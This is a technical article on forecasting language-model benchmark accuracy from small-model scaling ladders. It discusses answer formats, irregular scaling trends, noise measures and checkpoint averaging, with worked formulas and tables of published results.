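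On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the resulting errors in cross-entropy were between 4% and 5%, which is at most about 0.07 on a four-option test. Even these small errors contributed to accuracy forecasts that missed by 9 points or more.

In step 2, the curve for cross-entropy is a straight line that bends as accuracy approaches 100%. All the HellaSwag results used in the fit lay on the straight part, so they gave little information about where the bend should begin.

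Including the wrong options therefore made accuracy easier to calculate from the loss but made the loss harder to forecast. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that the wrong options carry necessary information that does not follow compute closely. Cross-entropy is also not a safe default, because task loss was clearly better on MMLU and HellaSwag, the two tasks with the most questions. The 0.1-point error on OpenBookQA is less persuasive than it looks because it amounts to less than one question out of 500.

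### How models learn to answer with letters

Multiple-choice questions that require a letter as the answer test two abilities. To answer a question about what the Earth's core is mostly made of, a model has to identify iron as the correct option and connect it with its letter, such as B. Researchers call this second step symbol binding. A low score can result from failure at either step or both.

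Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues separated the two in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) with a test that requires no knowledge. A typical question is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with yellow, grey, blue and pink as options A to D. The prompt already contains the answer, so the model only has to find the matching letter. The researchers asked the models each of 105 questions four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, so a model that always chose the same letter would score 25%.

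All the models tested scored 100% when they could reply with the color itself, so any failure with letters came from the format. Many models were perfect or nearly perfect with letters but much weaker on HellaSwag and MMLU, so their errors on those benchmarks had other causes.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also ran the color test on checkpoints from the training of Olmo 0724 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's score rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Some checkpoints that did well on colors still scored poorly on harder benchmarks. The model learned the format over a fairly short stretch of training, while its knowledge developed separately.

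The researchers then looked for the parts of the network responsible. They ran a model twice on the same question, with the options in a different order each time, copied one layer's internal state from one run into the other, and checked whether the model's answer changed. In the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 7B, copying the state of layer 24 out of 32 switched the answer. Most of the effect came from a single attention head, a component that moves information from one part of the text to another. Only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer had a noticeable influence on the answer letters.

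Reliance on so few components may help explain why the ability appears quickly, although the experiment did not test this directly.

Models seem to choose an option and produce its letter in partly separate steps. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers of the Olmo model initially favored A, B, C or D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats letter answering as a two-stage computation. It reviews evidence that models may first find the right option's position in the list and then the letter at that position.

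The margin between letters keeps growing after a model has learned the format. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the Olmo model usually ranked the correct letter first in the color test, but only by a small margin, which widened with further training. On harder benchmarks, the margin was still small at the end of training. When the margin is small, a slight change in the network can alter which letter ranks first, so letter scores may also vary more from one checkpoint to the next.

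### Forecasting a letter score

In the letter format, accuracy starts near chance, rises rapidly and then grows steadily. Bhagia and colleagues saw this pattern in both target models when they scored checkpoints from training. In each model, the rapid rise came at nearly the same point on every task, around 70,000 steps for the 7B model and 20,000 steps for the 13B. Since the tasks cover very different subjects, the common timing suggests the models were learning the format at that point.

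This history rules out the usual fit for step 2. The ladder models still scored at chance, so their accuracy showed no relation to loss. The target models' checkpoints did show a relation, but no sigmoid could fit it over the whole of training.

To get around this, Bhagia and colleagues fitted the sigmoid only to checkpoints from the steady period. For the 7B model, they used steps 170,000 to 450,000 out of 928,000, which required about half of the training run. For the 13B model, they used steps 50,000 to 150,000 out of 596,000, which required about a quarter. They still used the ladder to forecast the final task loss.

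The forecasts covered only MMLU and missed the final letter scores by 0.3 points for the 7B model and 0.4 points for the 13B model.

These errors are as small as those for answer text, but the forecasts were easier. The checkpoints came from the target itself and covered half or a quarter of its training, whereas the ladder extrapolated over a much wider gap. The researchers also chose which steps to use after seeing where each model's accuracy began to grow steadily.

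Luck also helped the forecast, because the errors in its two steps must have partly cancelled. Given the 7B model's actual task loss, the fitted curve missed its letter score by 3.0% in relative terms. That is at least 0.75 points for any score above chance, while the complete forecast missed by only 0.3 points.

The checkpoints required far more compute than the ladder. By the 6ND rule, training the 7B model to step 450,000 took about 15 times as much compute as training all 16 ladder models together, and training the 13B model to step 150,000 took about 19 times as much. A developer who is already training the target model needs no extra compute to produce the checkpoints. But the forecast is available only partway through the run, which is too late to help decide whether to start it, though it could still help decide whether to continue.

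### When the letter format becomes usable

The two target models reached the rapid rise at very different step counts but after similar amounts of compute. The table converts the reported steps into tokens, using each model's batch size, and then into compute. It also includes OLMo-7B-0424, which Gu and colleagues followed through training.

| Model | Rapid rise begins or occurs | Training tokens | Compute (operations) |
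|---|---|---|---|
| 7B target | About 70,000 steps | 294 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 13B target | About 20,000 steps | 168 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | Not stated in steps | About 400 billion | About 1.7 × 10²² |

The ladder's longest run used 2.0 × 10²¹ operations, about a sixth of what the 7B target had used by the time its score rose rapidly. It is therefore unsurprising that the ladder's letter scores were useless for forecasting.

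Three models from one developer cannot establish a general threshold, and other models don't fit this one well. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations. That is more compute than any of the three models above used, but the model's developers still found weaknesses in the letter format and trained it further to address them.

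For that later training, they used a larger model to write four multiple-choice questions about each web document in a set. Their comparison of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters suggests that practice with multiple-choice questions matters most when pretraining was short. Instruction tuning considerably raised the scores of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B on questions answered by letter. It made little or no difference to small models pretrained on more than 10 trillion tokens, which could already answer by letter.

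Model size alone is an even less reliable guide. In Gu and colleagues' comparison of 15 models, StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, scored higher with letters than with answer text on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, while Falcon, MPT and the original OLMo, each with about 7 billion parameters, did better with answer text. Training data and training length evidently also matter.

A developer with enough compute could extend the ladder past the rapid rise. The steady period that Bhagia and colleagues used began at about 3 × 10²² operations for both targets. Training one ladder model that far would take nearly six times as much compute as the whole existing ladder and 18% as much as the 7B target, but only 0.3% as much as a target trained with 10²⁵ operations.

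But this would not be enough to make the usual method work, because models of different sizes don't share a single curve linking task loss to accuracy in the letter format, as they do in the answer-text format. The 7B and 13B curves differed even in the steady period, and Bhagia and colleagues had to fit each one separately. A curve fitted to a smaller model's letter scores could therefore give the wrong accuracy for a larger model even if the loss forecast were exact.

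### Choosing a format for each model size

Gu and colleagues' OLMES standard keeps the better of the two scores, which makes a large difference for strong, fully trained models. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge when scored on answer letters and 69.0% when scored on answer text. The answer-text format also can't properly handle options such as "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't list the other options.

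The same rule can create a false trend in scores across model sizes. Under OLMES, Llama 2 7B scored 54.2% on ARC-Challenge and the 13B version scored 67.3%, a rise of 13.1 points, but the 7B score came from answer text and the 13B score from letters. On a public leaderboard that used answer text for both, the scores were 53.1% and 59.4%, a rise of 6.3 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the leaderboard used 25 solved examples in the prompt and OLMES used five, but the change of format probably accounts for about half of the 13.1-point rise. Anyone fitting a curve to the OLMES scores would mistake that half for an effect of model size.

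The risk varies by task. Scoring by letter beats scoring by answer text for seven of the 15 models on MMLU, for only the largest on PIQA and for none on HellaSwag or Winogrande. A forecaster can therefore use answer text for HellaSwag at any of these model sizes without lowering the score, but the choice matters a great deal on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. *Models Know Models Best* also treats the effect of format as task-dependent, and compares the two formats with and without solved examples.

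For models similar to OLMo 2, the compute figures above suggest the following rule.

| Model's training compute | Likely state of its letter scores | Format to use |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 10²² operations | At or near chance | Answer text only |
| About 10²² to 3 × 10²² | Rising fast as the model learns the format | Answer text for fitting; record letter scores but don't fit a curve to them |
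| Above about 3 × 10²² | Growing steadily | Answer text for comparison with the ladder; letters for reporting what the model can do, where they score higher |

The compute boundaries may differ for other model families, so a forecaster should test directly whether a model can use the format. Wiegreffe and colleagues' color test takes little enough compute to run on every checkpoint. A score near 25% means that the model's letter scores on other benchmarks contain little information about its knowledge. If the model scores near 100%, low scores on other benchmarks have some cause other than a failure to bind answers to letters.

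A forecast made before training should normally predict the answer-text score. If the developer will publish the better of the two scores, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* does, the answer-text forecast is an estimated minimum for the published score, subject to the forecast's own error. Developers can forecast the letter score only after the target model's letter score has gone through its rapid rise and there are enough checkpoints to fit.

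## Telling a noisy trend from a wrong curve

Before trusting or changing a fit, a forecaster needs to know whether the small models' scores scatter around the right curve or follow a different one. With only a few models, the two cases can look much the same on a plot.

### Accurate averages, inaccurate single tasks

A forecast of the average over many tasks can be very accurate even when forecasts for the individual tasks are poor. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They predicted the average error rate, the share of questions a model gets wrong, from L, the loss on held-out C4 text:

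$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here ε is the error rate at very high loss, and k and γ set how the error rate falls as the loss decreases. This curve bends in only one direction, whereas the sigmoid in the ladder method also levels off as accuracy approaches 100%.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the curve to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. They then forecast the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much compute as the six together. The table shows the relative error in the predicted error rate. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

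| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.1% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% |

These are percentages of the error rate, not of accuracy. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, a forecast error of 80% means the forecast is off by 24 percentage points.

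Gadre and colleagues describe forecasts for single tasks as much noisier than forecasts for the average across tasks. But checkpoint noise is unlikely to have caused the HellaSwag errors, because HellaSwag had the lowest relative noise in accuracy of the ten tasks in the ladder study. A wrong curve is a more plausible cause. If HellaSwag scores stay near chance, then climb and later level off, a curve that bends only one way cannot fit them.

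An average is easier to forecast than a single task because tasks above the common curve can offset tasks below it. The 0.05% error for RedPajama was also partly luck, since leaving the 1.4B model out of the fit raised the error to 10.6%.

The choice of tasks helped too. The researchers started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. They report that adding tasks near chance does not invalidate their results, but the main average covers only tasks that small models had begun to learn.

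### Six kinds of trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks and judged that only 18 (39%) improved predictably. On those tasks, scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The other 28 fell into five irregular classes.

| Class | What happens to scores as the loss falls | Would less noise help? |
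|---|---|---|
| Predictable | They improve along the expected line | Yes, but the fit is already usable |
| Noisy | They improve, with wide scatter | Yes |
| Trendless | They show no clear direction | Only if the noise is hiding a trend |
| Inverse | They get worse | No |
| Nonmonotonic | They change direction | No |
| Breakthrough | They rise suddenly, in an S-shape | No; the task needs a different curve |

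Noise defines only one of the five irregular classes, though it may also explain some of the tasks in another. Inverse, nonmonotonic and breakthrough tasks would depart from the line even if their scores were measured perfectly.

The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fit one family of curves, not the share that anyone can forecast. Breakthrough tasks count as irregular because a sigmoid fits them better than a line, but Bhagia and colleagues use a sigmoid for every task. Lourie, Hu and Cho object to the sigmoid because it is difficult to extrapolate. Small models that score near chance give little indication of where accuracy will start to rise.

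The classification also measures how closely a curve fits existing models, without testing whether a curve fitted to the smaller models predicts the larger ones. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another researcher could classify borderline tasks differently.

Many of the 46 tasks were also too hard for the models. Gadre and colleagues had set 29 of them aside because no model with 154 million parameters scored well above chance on any of them. If a plot for one of these tasks shows no trend, the models may simply have been too small. Difficulty can't explain every irregular trend, because CommonsenseQA passed that filter and Lourie, Hu and Cho still found that scores on it changed direction.

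Software errors can also produce irregular trends. Lourie, Hu and Cho left Social IQa out of their analysis because the evaluation software behind some of the data contained wrong answers for that task. A forecaster who sees scores fall with scale should check the answer key before looking for other causes.

### How the choice of text and models changes a trend

A task's trend can look different when the forecaster measures loss on different text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, first using loss on C4 text and then using loss on code in 100 programming languages.

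When the researchers plotted HellaSwag scores against loss on C4 text, the models trained on C4 and those trained on RedPajama fell on the same curve. When they used loss on code instead, the C4 models appeared much better at HellaSwag, even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models were ahead when compared by C4 loss but behind when compared by code loss.

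The models' test scores were the same in both comparisons, and only their losses differed. A likely reason is that RedPajama includes code, while C4 is mostly ordinary English. A model trained on C4 therefore has a high loss on code relative to its ability in English, which shifts its whole curve along the loss axis.

This reversal can't occur between ladder models and a target trained on the same mix, but it matters when a developer uses these curves to choose between mixes. Comparing the models' scores at equal compute instead of equal loss avoids the problem because the comparison no longer depends on the validation text.

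Whether a trend is visible can also depend on the range of models. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results on ten tasks with results on the same tasks from DataDecide, a set of models that the Allen Institute for AI trained on many different data mixes. BoolQ appeared to have no trend in 200 DataDecide checkpoints, but a trend was visible in Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range of losses.

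The formula for the standard error of a straight line's slope shows why:

$$SE(\text{slope}) = \frac{\sigma}{s_L\sqrt{n-1}}$$

Here σ is the scatter in the scores, s_L is the standard deviation of the models' losses and n is the number of models. Halving the spread of losses doubles the uncertainty in the slope, and offsetting that would take about four times as many models. BoolQ is especially vulnerable because its checkpoint noise was 1.9 points in the ladder study. If the models' losses are so similar that the expected improvement is only 2 points, the noise can easily hide it.

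CommonsenseQA scores, by contrast, followed a clean curve in the DataDecide models but not in Gadre and colleagues'. The two projects used different evaluation software, and Gadre and colleagues' version had fewer answer options for this task, so the chance level was higher. MMLU scores improved in both sets of models, but the shape of the trend and the amount of scatter differed. A clean trend in a published study is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's own models will follow it.

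### The dispute over sudden jumps

Breakthrough tasks were already the subject of a dispute about "emergent abilities", the term Wei and colleagues (2022) used for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the choice of metric can create the jump. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are correct, and each token has the same independent chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance per token then gets 0.6% of the answers right, rising to 11% at 80%, 35% at 90% and 60% at 95%. Per-token accuracy improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Gadre and colleagues point out that this example is a special case of their curve, with ε and k equal to 1 and γ equal to the number of tokens.

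Later research only partly supports this explanation. *Small-Scale Experiments* summarizes evidence that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that some jumps remain, and that the trend can be smooth or sudden depending on the random seed. A forecaster with only one run at each size could therefore mistake the effect of a seed for a change that occurs at a particular scale.

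Jumps can also arise from mixing easy and hard questions. Wu and Lo (2024) grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and then improved steadily. These changes initially cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat until scores on easy questions began to improve steadily. Plotting easy and hard questions separately can reveal these changes.

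### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

One response to the irregular trends is to drop loss from the forecast altogether. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple fitted accuracy directly to training compute. They kept the number of training tokens per parameter fixed at 20 and used this formula:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

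C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each task. On multiple-choice tasks, Q is not the raw accuracy but the share of the distance from chance to 100% that the model has covered:

$$Q = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

The average score of ten very small models serves as the estimate of the chance level. On a four-option test with a chance level of 25%, for example, an accuracy of 62.5% gives Q = 0.5. If α is 0.3, ten times more compute halves −log Q, which raises Q to 0.71 and accuracy to 78%. The formula has only two constants but produces an S-shaped curve.

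The researchers trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. For the main test, they fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then used it to forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table shows the average absolute errors in percentage points.

| Type of task | Errors by task |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, scored by answer text | SciQ 0.5, ARC-Challenge 0.7, Winogrande 1.2, PIQA 1.5, ARC-Easy 1.9, HellaSwag 3.0 |
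| Short answers and word prediction | WebQS 1.7, LAMBADA 2.6, TriviaQA 2.6 |
| School maths problems | GSM8K 5.6 |
| Programming | LBPP 1.5, HumanEval 1.7 |

The average error was 2.0 points. MMLU is not among the twelve tasks, and none uses the answer-letter format, in which small models score near chance.

The researchers had kept the larger runs out of the fit, so this was a true extrapolation, but a short one. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models in the fit had about 7 billion parameters, as many as the smaller of Bhagia and colleagues' two targets. The ladder forecasts spanned a roughly 80-fold gap in compute. The 0.7-point error on ARC-Challenge shows that the task's scores can follow a smooth curve closely, but not that the formula would have avoided the ladder's 10.4-point miss.

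To limit noise, the researchers left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, where scores varied more. This sensible filter also restricts which tasks the method can forecast. If a task stays at chance until a sudden jump, the filter removes every run before the jump, leaving the forecaster nothing to fit. The researchers acknowledge that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that differs between tasks.

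They also compared the formula with two-step methods on their own runs. The average relative error was 2.0% for the direct formula, 6.4% for a two-step fit with a sigmoid and 6.7% for one with a straight line. The table above gives an average of 4.7% for the same direct formula, and the paper does not explain the difference. The six multiple-choice tasks alone average 1.9%, so the comparison may cover only those.

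Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's poorer performance to errors in the loss forecast, which the second step magnifies. They predicted loss from compute alone, so their result is not direct evidence against Bhagia and colleagues' version, which uses model size and the amount of training data as separate inputs. In Bhagia and colleagues' ladder study, the one-step fit did slightly worse on average than the two-step fit.

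A "broken" scaling law, which allows the trend to change at one point, fitted the training runs more closely than the two-constant formula, with an average R² of 0.993 against 0.986. However, its forecasts were slightly worse, with an error of 2.7%.

The results still depend on the training data. When the researchers trained a second set of models only on C4, the formula again fitted eight tasks well, but the models scored at chance on mathematics and programming. In another test, they varied the number of tokens per parameter and used separate terms for model size and data. The average error on the held-out runs was 1.8 points.

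### Learning the curve from other training runs

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, whose authors include Lourie, Hu and Cho, replaces the formula with a small neural network called NeuNeu. The network predicts a model's accuracy later in training from its accuracy at earlier checkpoints, the compute between them and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 DataDecide runs, so it could learn many shapes of curve from examples.

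They tested it by giving it the first 20% of a new training run and having it predict the other 80%. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve, even though the logistic curve was given the model's true later loss, which nobody would know in a real forecast.

Unlike a ladder, NeuNeu was always given the beginning of the run it was forecasting. The test runs included models with up to 12 billion parameters, far larger than the 1-billion-parameter maximum in its training data. But a developer would have to complete a fifth of the target's training before making the forecast, whereas Bhagia and colleagues' entire ladder took 3.2% of the 7B target's compute.

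The 66 tasks in the average are also less varied than their number implies, because MMLU's 57 subjects appear to count as separate tasks. Combining their average error of 2.02 points with the 1.78-point average for the nine other tasks gives the overall average of 1.99. All 66 are classification tasks, and the researchers note that tests with generated answers may behave differently.

The results for individual tasks help separate noise from a wrong curve. The table compares the errors of three methods, in percentage points. The first method always predicts the task's average score in the training data.

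| Task | Average score | Logistic curve | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| MMLU subjects | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

On HellaSwag, NeuNeu removed almost all of the logistic curve's error. Most of that error must have been systematic, because no method could have predicted random fluctuations in later scores. On BoolQ, NeuNeu did little better than the logistic curve, and none of the other methods in the study got its error below 5.2 points. These results are consistent with noise causing most of the BoolQ error, but also with a pattern that every method missed.

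NeuNeu's improvement came partly from adjusting to the early scores of each run, not only from a more flexible curve. The logistic method used one curve per task, fitted to many runs. A version of NeuNeu given only the early scores, without the loss, achieved about 90% of the improvement. Forecasters who already have part of the target model's training run should therefore use its scores, even if they don't use a neural network.

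The researchers do not describe smoothing the scores before measuring errors, but they made NeuNeu less dependent on any one checkpoint by randomly removing 40% of the checkpoints during training.

### Checking the curve on a new task

A **residual** is the gap between a small model's actual result and the fitted curve. If noise is the only problem, the residuals should be scattered on both sides of zero. If the curve is wrong, they tend to form a pattern, such as positive values in the middle and negative ones at both ends. Residuals should be plotted against both model size and tokens per parameter, because a pattern may appear in only one of the plots. Bhagia and colleagues' cross-entropy fit had such a pattern between short and long training runs.

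The size of the residuals can be compared with the measured noise:

$$\chi^2_{\nu} = \frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

Here rᵢ is the residual for model i, σᵢ is the noise in its result, n is the number of models and k is the number of fitted constants. A value near 1 is consistent with noise alone. For 16 models and five constants, noise would produce a value above about 1.8 only 5% of the time.

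Residuals much larger than the checkpoint noise don't prove that the curve is wrong, because checkpoint noise doesn't include the variation between training runs. In the ladder study, the average residual in the loss fit was more than twice the checkpoint noise on ARC-Challenge and about four times the noise on MMLU, after allowing for the averaging over five checkpoints, yet the MMLU forecast was accurate. The pattern of the residuals is more informative than their size unless the forecaster has also measured how much results vary between seeds.

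Adding models that cover a wider range of losses may clarify a flat or scattered trend. Larger models are usually more useful than smaller ones, which may only add scores near chance. If the slope stays about the same and its uncertainty shrinks, the earlier problem was noise. If the slope changes, the curve probably has the wrong shape.

If a forecast uses general loss, the fit can be repeated with a different validation text, such as code instead of web pages. If the two forecasts for the target differ by much more than the noise, the result depends on the choice of text, and the forecaster has no strong reason to prefer either one. Task loss avoids this choice, though it has its own errors.

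To test the curve, a forecaster can hold out the largest models, fit the curve to the smaller ones and compare the prediction errors with the noise. In Bhagia and colleagues' ladder, this would mean fitting the 12 runs of the three smaller sizes and predicting the four runs of the 1.3B model. If all four errors are in the same direction and much larger than the noise, the curve is probably wrong, although something else specific to the 1.3B runs could also explain the errors.

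The held-out errors can also be used to estimate the forecast's error bar, but they will usually be too small. The longest 1.3B run used only about three times as much compute as the longest 760M run, while the gap to the 7B target is 80-fold. A curve that fails over a factor of three should not be extended to the target, but one that passes may still fail there. Repeating the test with different cut-offs shows whether the errors grow with distance.

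## Reducing the noise before forecasting

If noise is part of the problem, a forecaster can average over checkpoints, switch to a steadier metric, drop the worst parts of a benchmark or combine several tasks. Some of these remedies also change what the forecast predicts.

### Signal, noise and their ratio

Half a point of checkpoint noise does little harm on a benchmark where similar models' scores range over 20 points. If the scores range over only one point, the same noise makes it very hard to tell the models apart. Heineman and colleagues therefore compare noise with signal, which they define as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a set of models with similar training compute, divided by the mean score:

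$$\text{Signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|}{\bar{m}}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the relative checkpoint noise.

Suppose five small models, each trained on a different data mix, score 40%, 41%, 43%, 44% and 47%. The highest and lowest scores differ by 7 points and the mean is 43%, so the signal is 7/43, or 0.163. The last five checkpoints of the middle model score 43.6%, 42.8%, 43.4%, 43.2% and 43.0%. These scores have a standard deviation of 0.32 points and a mean of 43.2%, so the relative noise is 0.0073. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.163/0.0073, or about 22.

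Two benchmarks with similar signals can have very different signal-to-noise ratios. Across 25 small models, the signal was 0.056 for CommonsenseQA and 0.054 for MMLU, but the relative noise was about 0.010 for CommonsenseQA and 0.004 for MMLU. The ratio was therefore about 6 for CommonsenseQA and 14 for MMLU.

The gap between the best and worst models depends on only two scores, so one failed training run can inflate it. Heineman and colleagues tried more than 20 measures of spread and chose this gap because it gave the best results. The relative standard deviation of the models' scores did almost as well and is safer when one model is an outlier.

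The ratio also changes with model size. For Social IQa, it was 8.7 among models comparable to the 1.5B OLMo 2 and fell to 2.0 at the 32B scale. For a 500-problem mathematics test, it rose from 0.9 at 1.5B to 4.5 at 7B. The signal in these figures comes from other developers' models, which differ in design as well as data, so a developer comparing only data mixes would probably see a smaller spread.

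### Decision accuracy

For developers choosing between training corpora, decision accuracy is the share of pairs that the small models rank in the same order as the large ones:

$$\text{Decision accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order at both sizes}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Random guessing gives a decision accuracy of 50%. Without ties, Kendall's τ, a standard rank correlation, equals twice the decision accuracy minus 1.

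Noise lowers decision accuracy by swapping models with similar scores. If two models' true scores differ by Δ and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise σ, the chance of ranking them correctly is:

$$P(\text{correct order}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference equal to the noise gives the right order 76% of the time, and a difference twice the noise gives it 92% of the time.

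*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured decision accuracy directly by training 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Each model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, the correct winner was the corpus whose 1-billion-parameter models scored higher on average over the three seeds.

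Ranking the corpora by the scores of 150M models gave the right order for about 80% of pairs. Each 150M run used about 2% as much compute as a 1B run. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes did no better for the same compute. A scaling law can in principle predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size cannot, but any such advantage was too small to improve the choice of corpus in these experiments. Every model had the same number of tokens per parameter, so the study did not test formulas with separate terms for size and data.

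Heineman and colleagues used the same models to test whether the signal-to-noise ratio identifies benchmarks that are good for such decisions. The ratio correlated with decision accuracy (R = 0.791, R² = 0.626), while signal alone and noise alone correlated only weakly with it.

High decision accuracy does not guarantee an accurate forecast, however. On ARC-Challenge, 150M models ranked 83% of pairs of corpora correctly, but a scaling-law forecast for the 13B OLMo 2 model had a relative error of 9.7%. On Social IQa, the relative error was only 0.4%, but decision accuracy was 55%, barely better than guessing. An error that lowers every forecast by the same amount does not change the ranking, while a small error can reverse the order of two corpora with nearly equal scores. The correlation of 0.791 therefore supports using the ratio to choose benchmarks for comparing data mixes, but it is not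 evidence that a high ratio makes a score easy to forecast.

### Averaging checkpoints

If checkpoint noise is independent, averaging a model's scores over its last five checkpoints cuts the noise by more than half and requires only the extra scoring. For two models whose true scores differ by one standard deviation of single-checkpoint noise, this raises the chance of ranking them correctly from 76% to 94%.

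Heineman and colleagues averaged the last five checkpoints of each ladder model before fitting the curves, and the prediction error for the 13B target fell on 20 of 30 tasks. If averaging made no difference, a result at least this good would occur about 5% of the time. The table shows some of the absolute errors, in percentage points.

| Task | Final checkpoint only | Average of last five |
|---|---|---|
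| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| BoolQ | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| MBPP (short programming problems) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| MMLU | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Winogrande | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| GSM Symbolic P1 (harder school maths) | 27.2 | 83.6 |

On six of the 20 tasks that improved, the error fell by no more than 0.03 points. Most of the largest gains were in mathematics, as was the worst failure, GSM Symbolic P1. The errors on that task imply that the 13B model scored about 15%, while the forecast from averaged checkpoints was about 99%. The likely cause is an unstable fit, because the ladder models probably solved hardly any of the problems.

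Averaging also made little difference when 60M models ranked corpora by their accuracy on a single task. Averaging checkpoints of both the small and large models raised decision accuracy from 71.1% to 72.3% on HellaSwag and lowered it from 82.9% to 82.0% on ARC-Challenge. But for the average score over all 30 tasks, it raised decision accuracy from 62% to 77%.

Smoothing also helps a developer decide whether to stop a weak run early. Heineman and colleagues found that, at almost every point in training, a moving average that gave recent checkpoints more weight predicted the models' final ranking better than a single checkpoint did. A simple average over too long a period can understate a model's current level if its scores are still rising, because it includes older, lower scores.

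### Replacing accuracy with bits per byte

Unlike accuracy, bits per byte changes whenever the probability of the correct answer changes. Replacing the usual score with bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K.

The researchers forecast both metrics for the 13B model, and the relative error was lower with bits per byte on 73% of benchmarks. Those forecasts used ladder models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer. The full results also list forecasts that apparently used the whole 25-model ladder, which goes up to 3.2 billion parameters. The table shows the relative errors for both sets of forecasts, and the second set uses final checkpoints.

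| Benchmark | Usual score, up to 1B | Bits per byte, up to 1B | Usual score, full ladder | Bits per byte, full ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 23.6% | 1.0% | 11.6% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K | 38.6% | 5.9% | 20.6% | 5.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7% | 2.1% | 13.0% | 3.2% |
| MMLU | 4.3% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| AutoBencher | 0.2% | 4.5% | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| Jeopardy | 3.5% | 18.6% | 0.7% | 18.5% |
| SQuAD | 7.6% | 27.8% | 3.2% | 32.4% |

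In both comparisons, Jeopardy (quiz questions) and SQuAD (questions about a passage) were much harder to forecast in bits per byte than with the usual score. Noise is an unlikely cause, because their signal-to-noise ratios were slightly higher in bits per byte. For AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, using bits per byte raised the error in the first comparison but lowered it in the second. This was mainly because the error for the usual score was 0.2% in the first comparison and 7.5% in the second.

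Bits per byte on the correct answer is the task loss that the ladder method predicts in step 1, so forecasting it alone leaves out the conversion to accuracy. A developer who needs to know how many questions a model will get right still has to make that conversion, which can add error. With the full ladder, the ARC-Challenge forecast was off by 3.2% in bits per byte but by 13.0% in accuracy. Bits per byte is an even less direct measure of accuracy in programming, because a model can write a correct program that looks nothing like the reference solution.

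The same caution applies to choosing data. Using bits per byte raised decision accuracy on 90% of benchmarks, including from 51% to 90% on the mathematics test Minerva MATH. But Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same metric at both sizes, so the 90% on Minerva MATH is how often small models' scores correctly predicted which large models would have better bits per byte.

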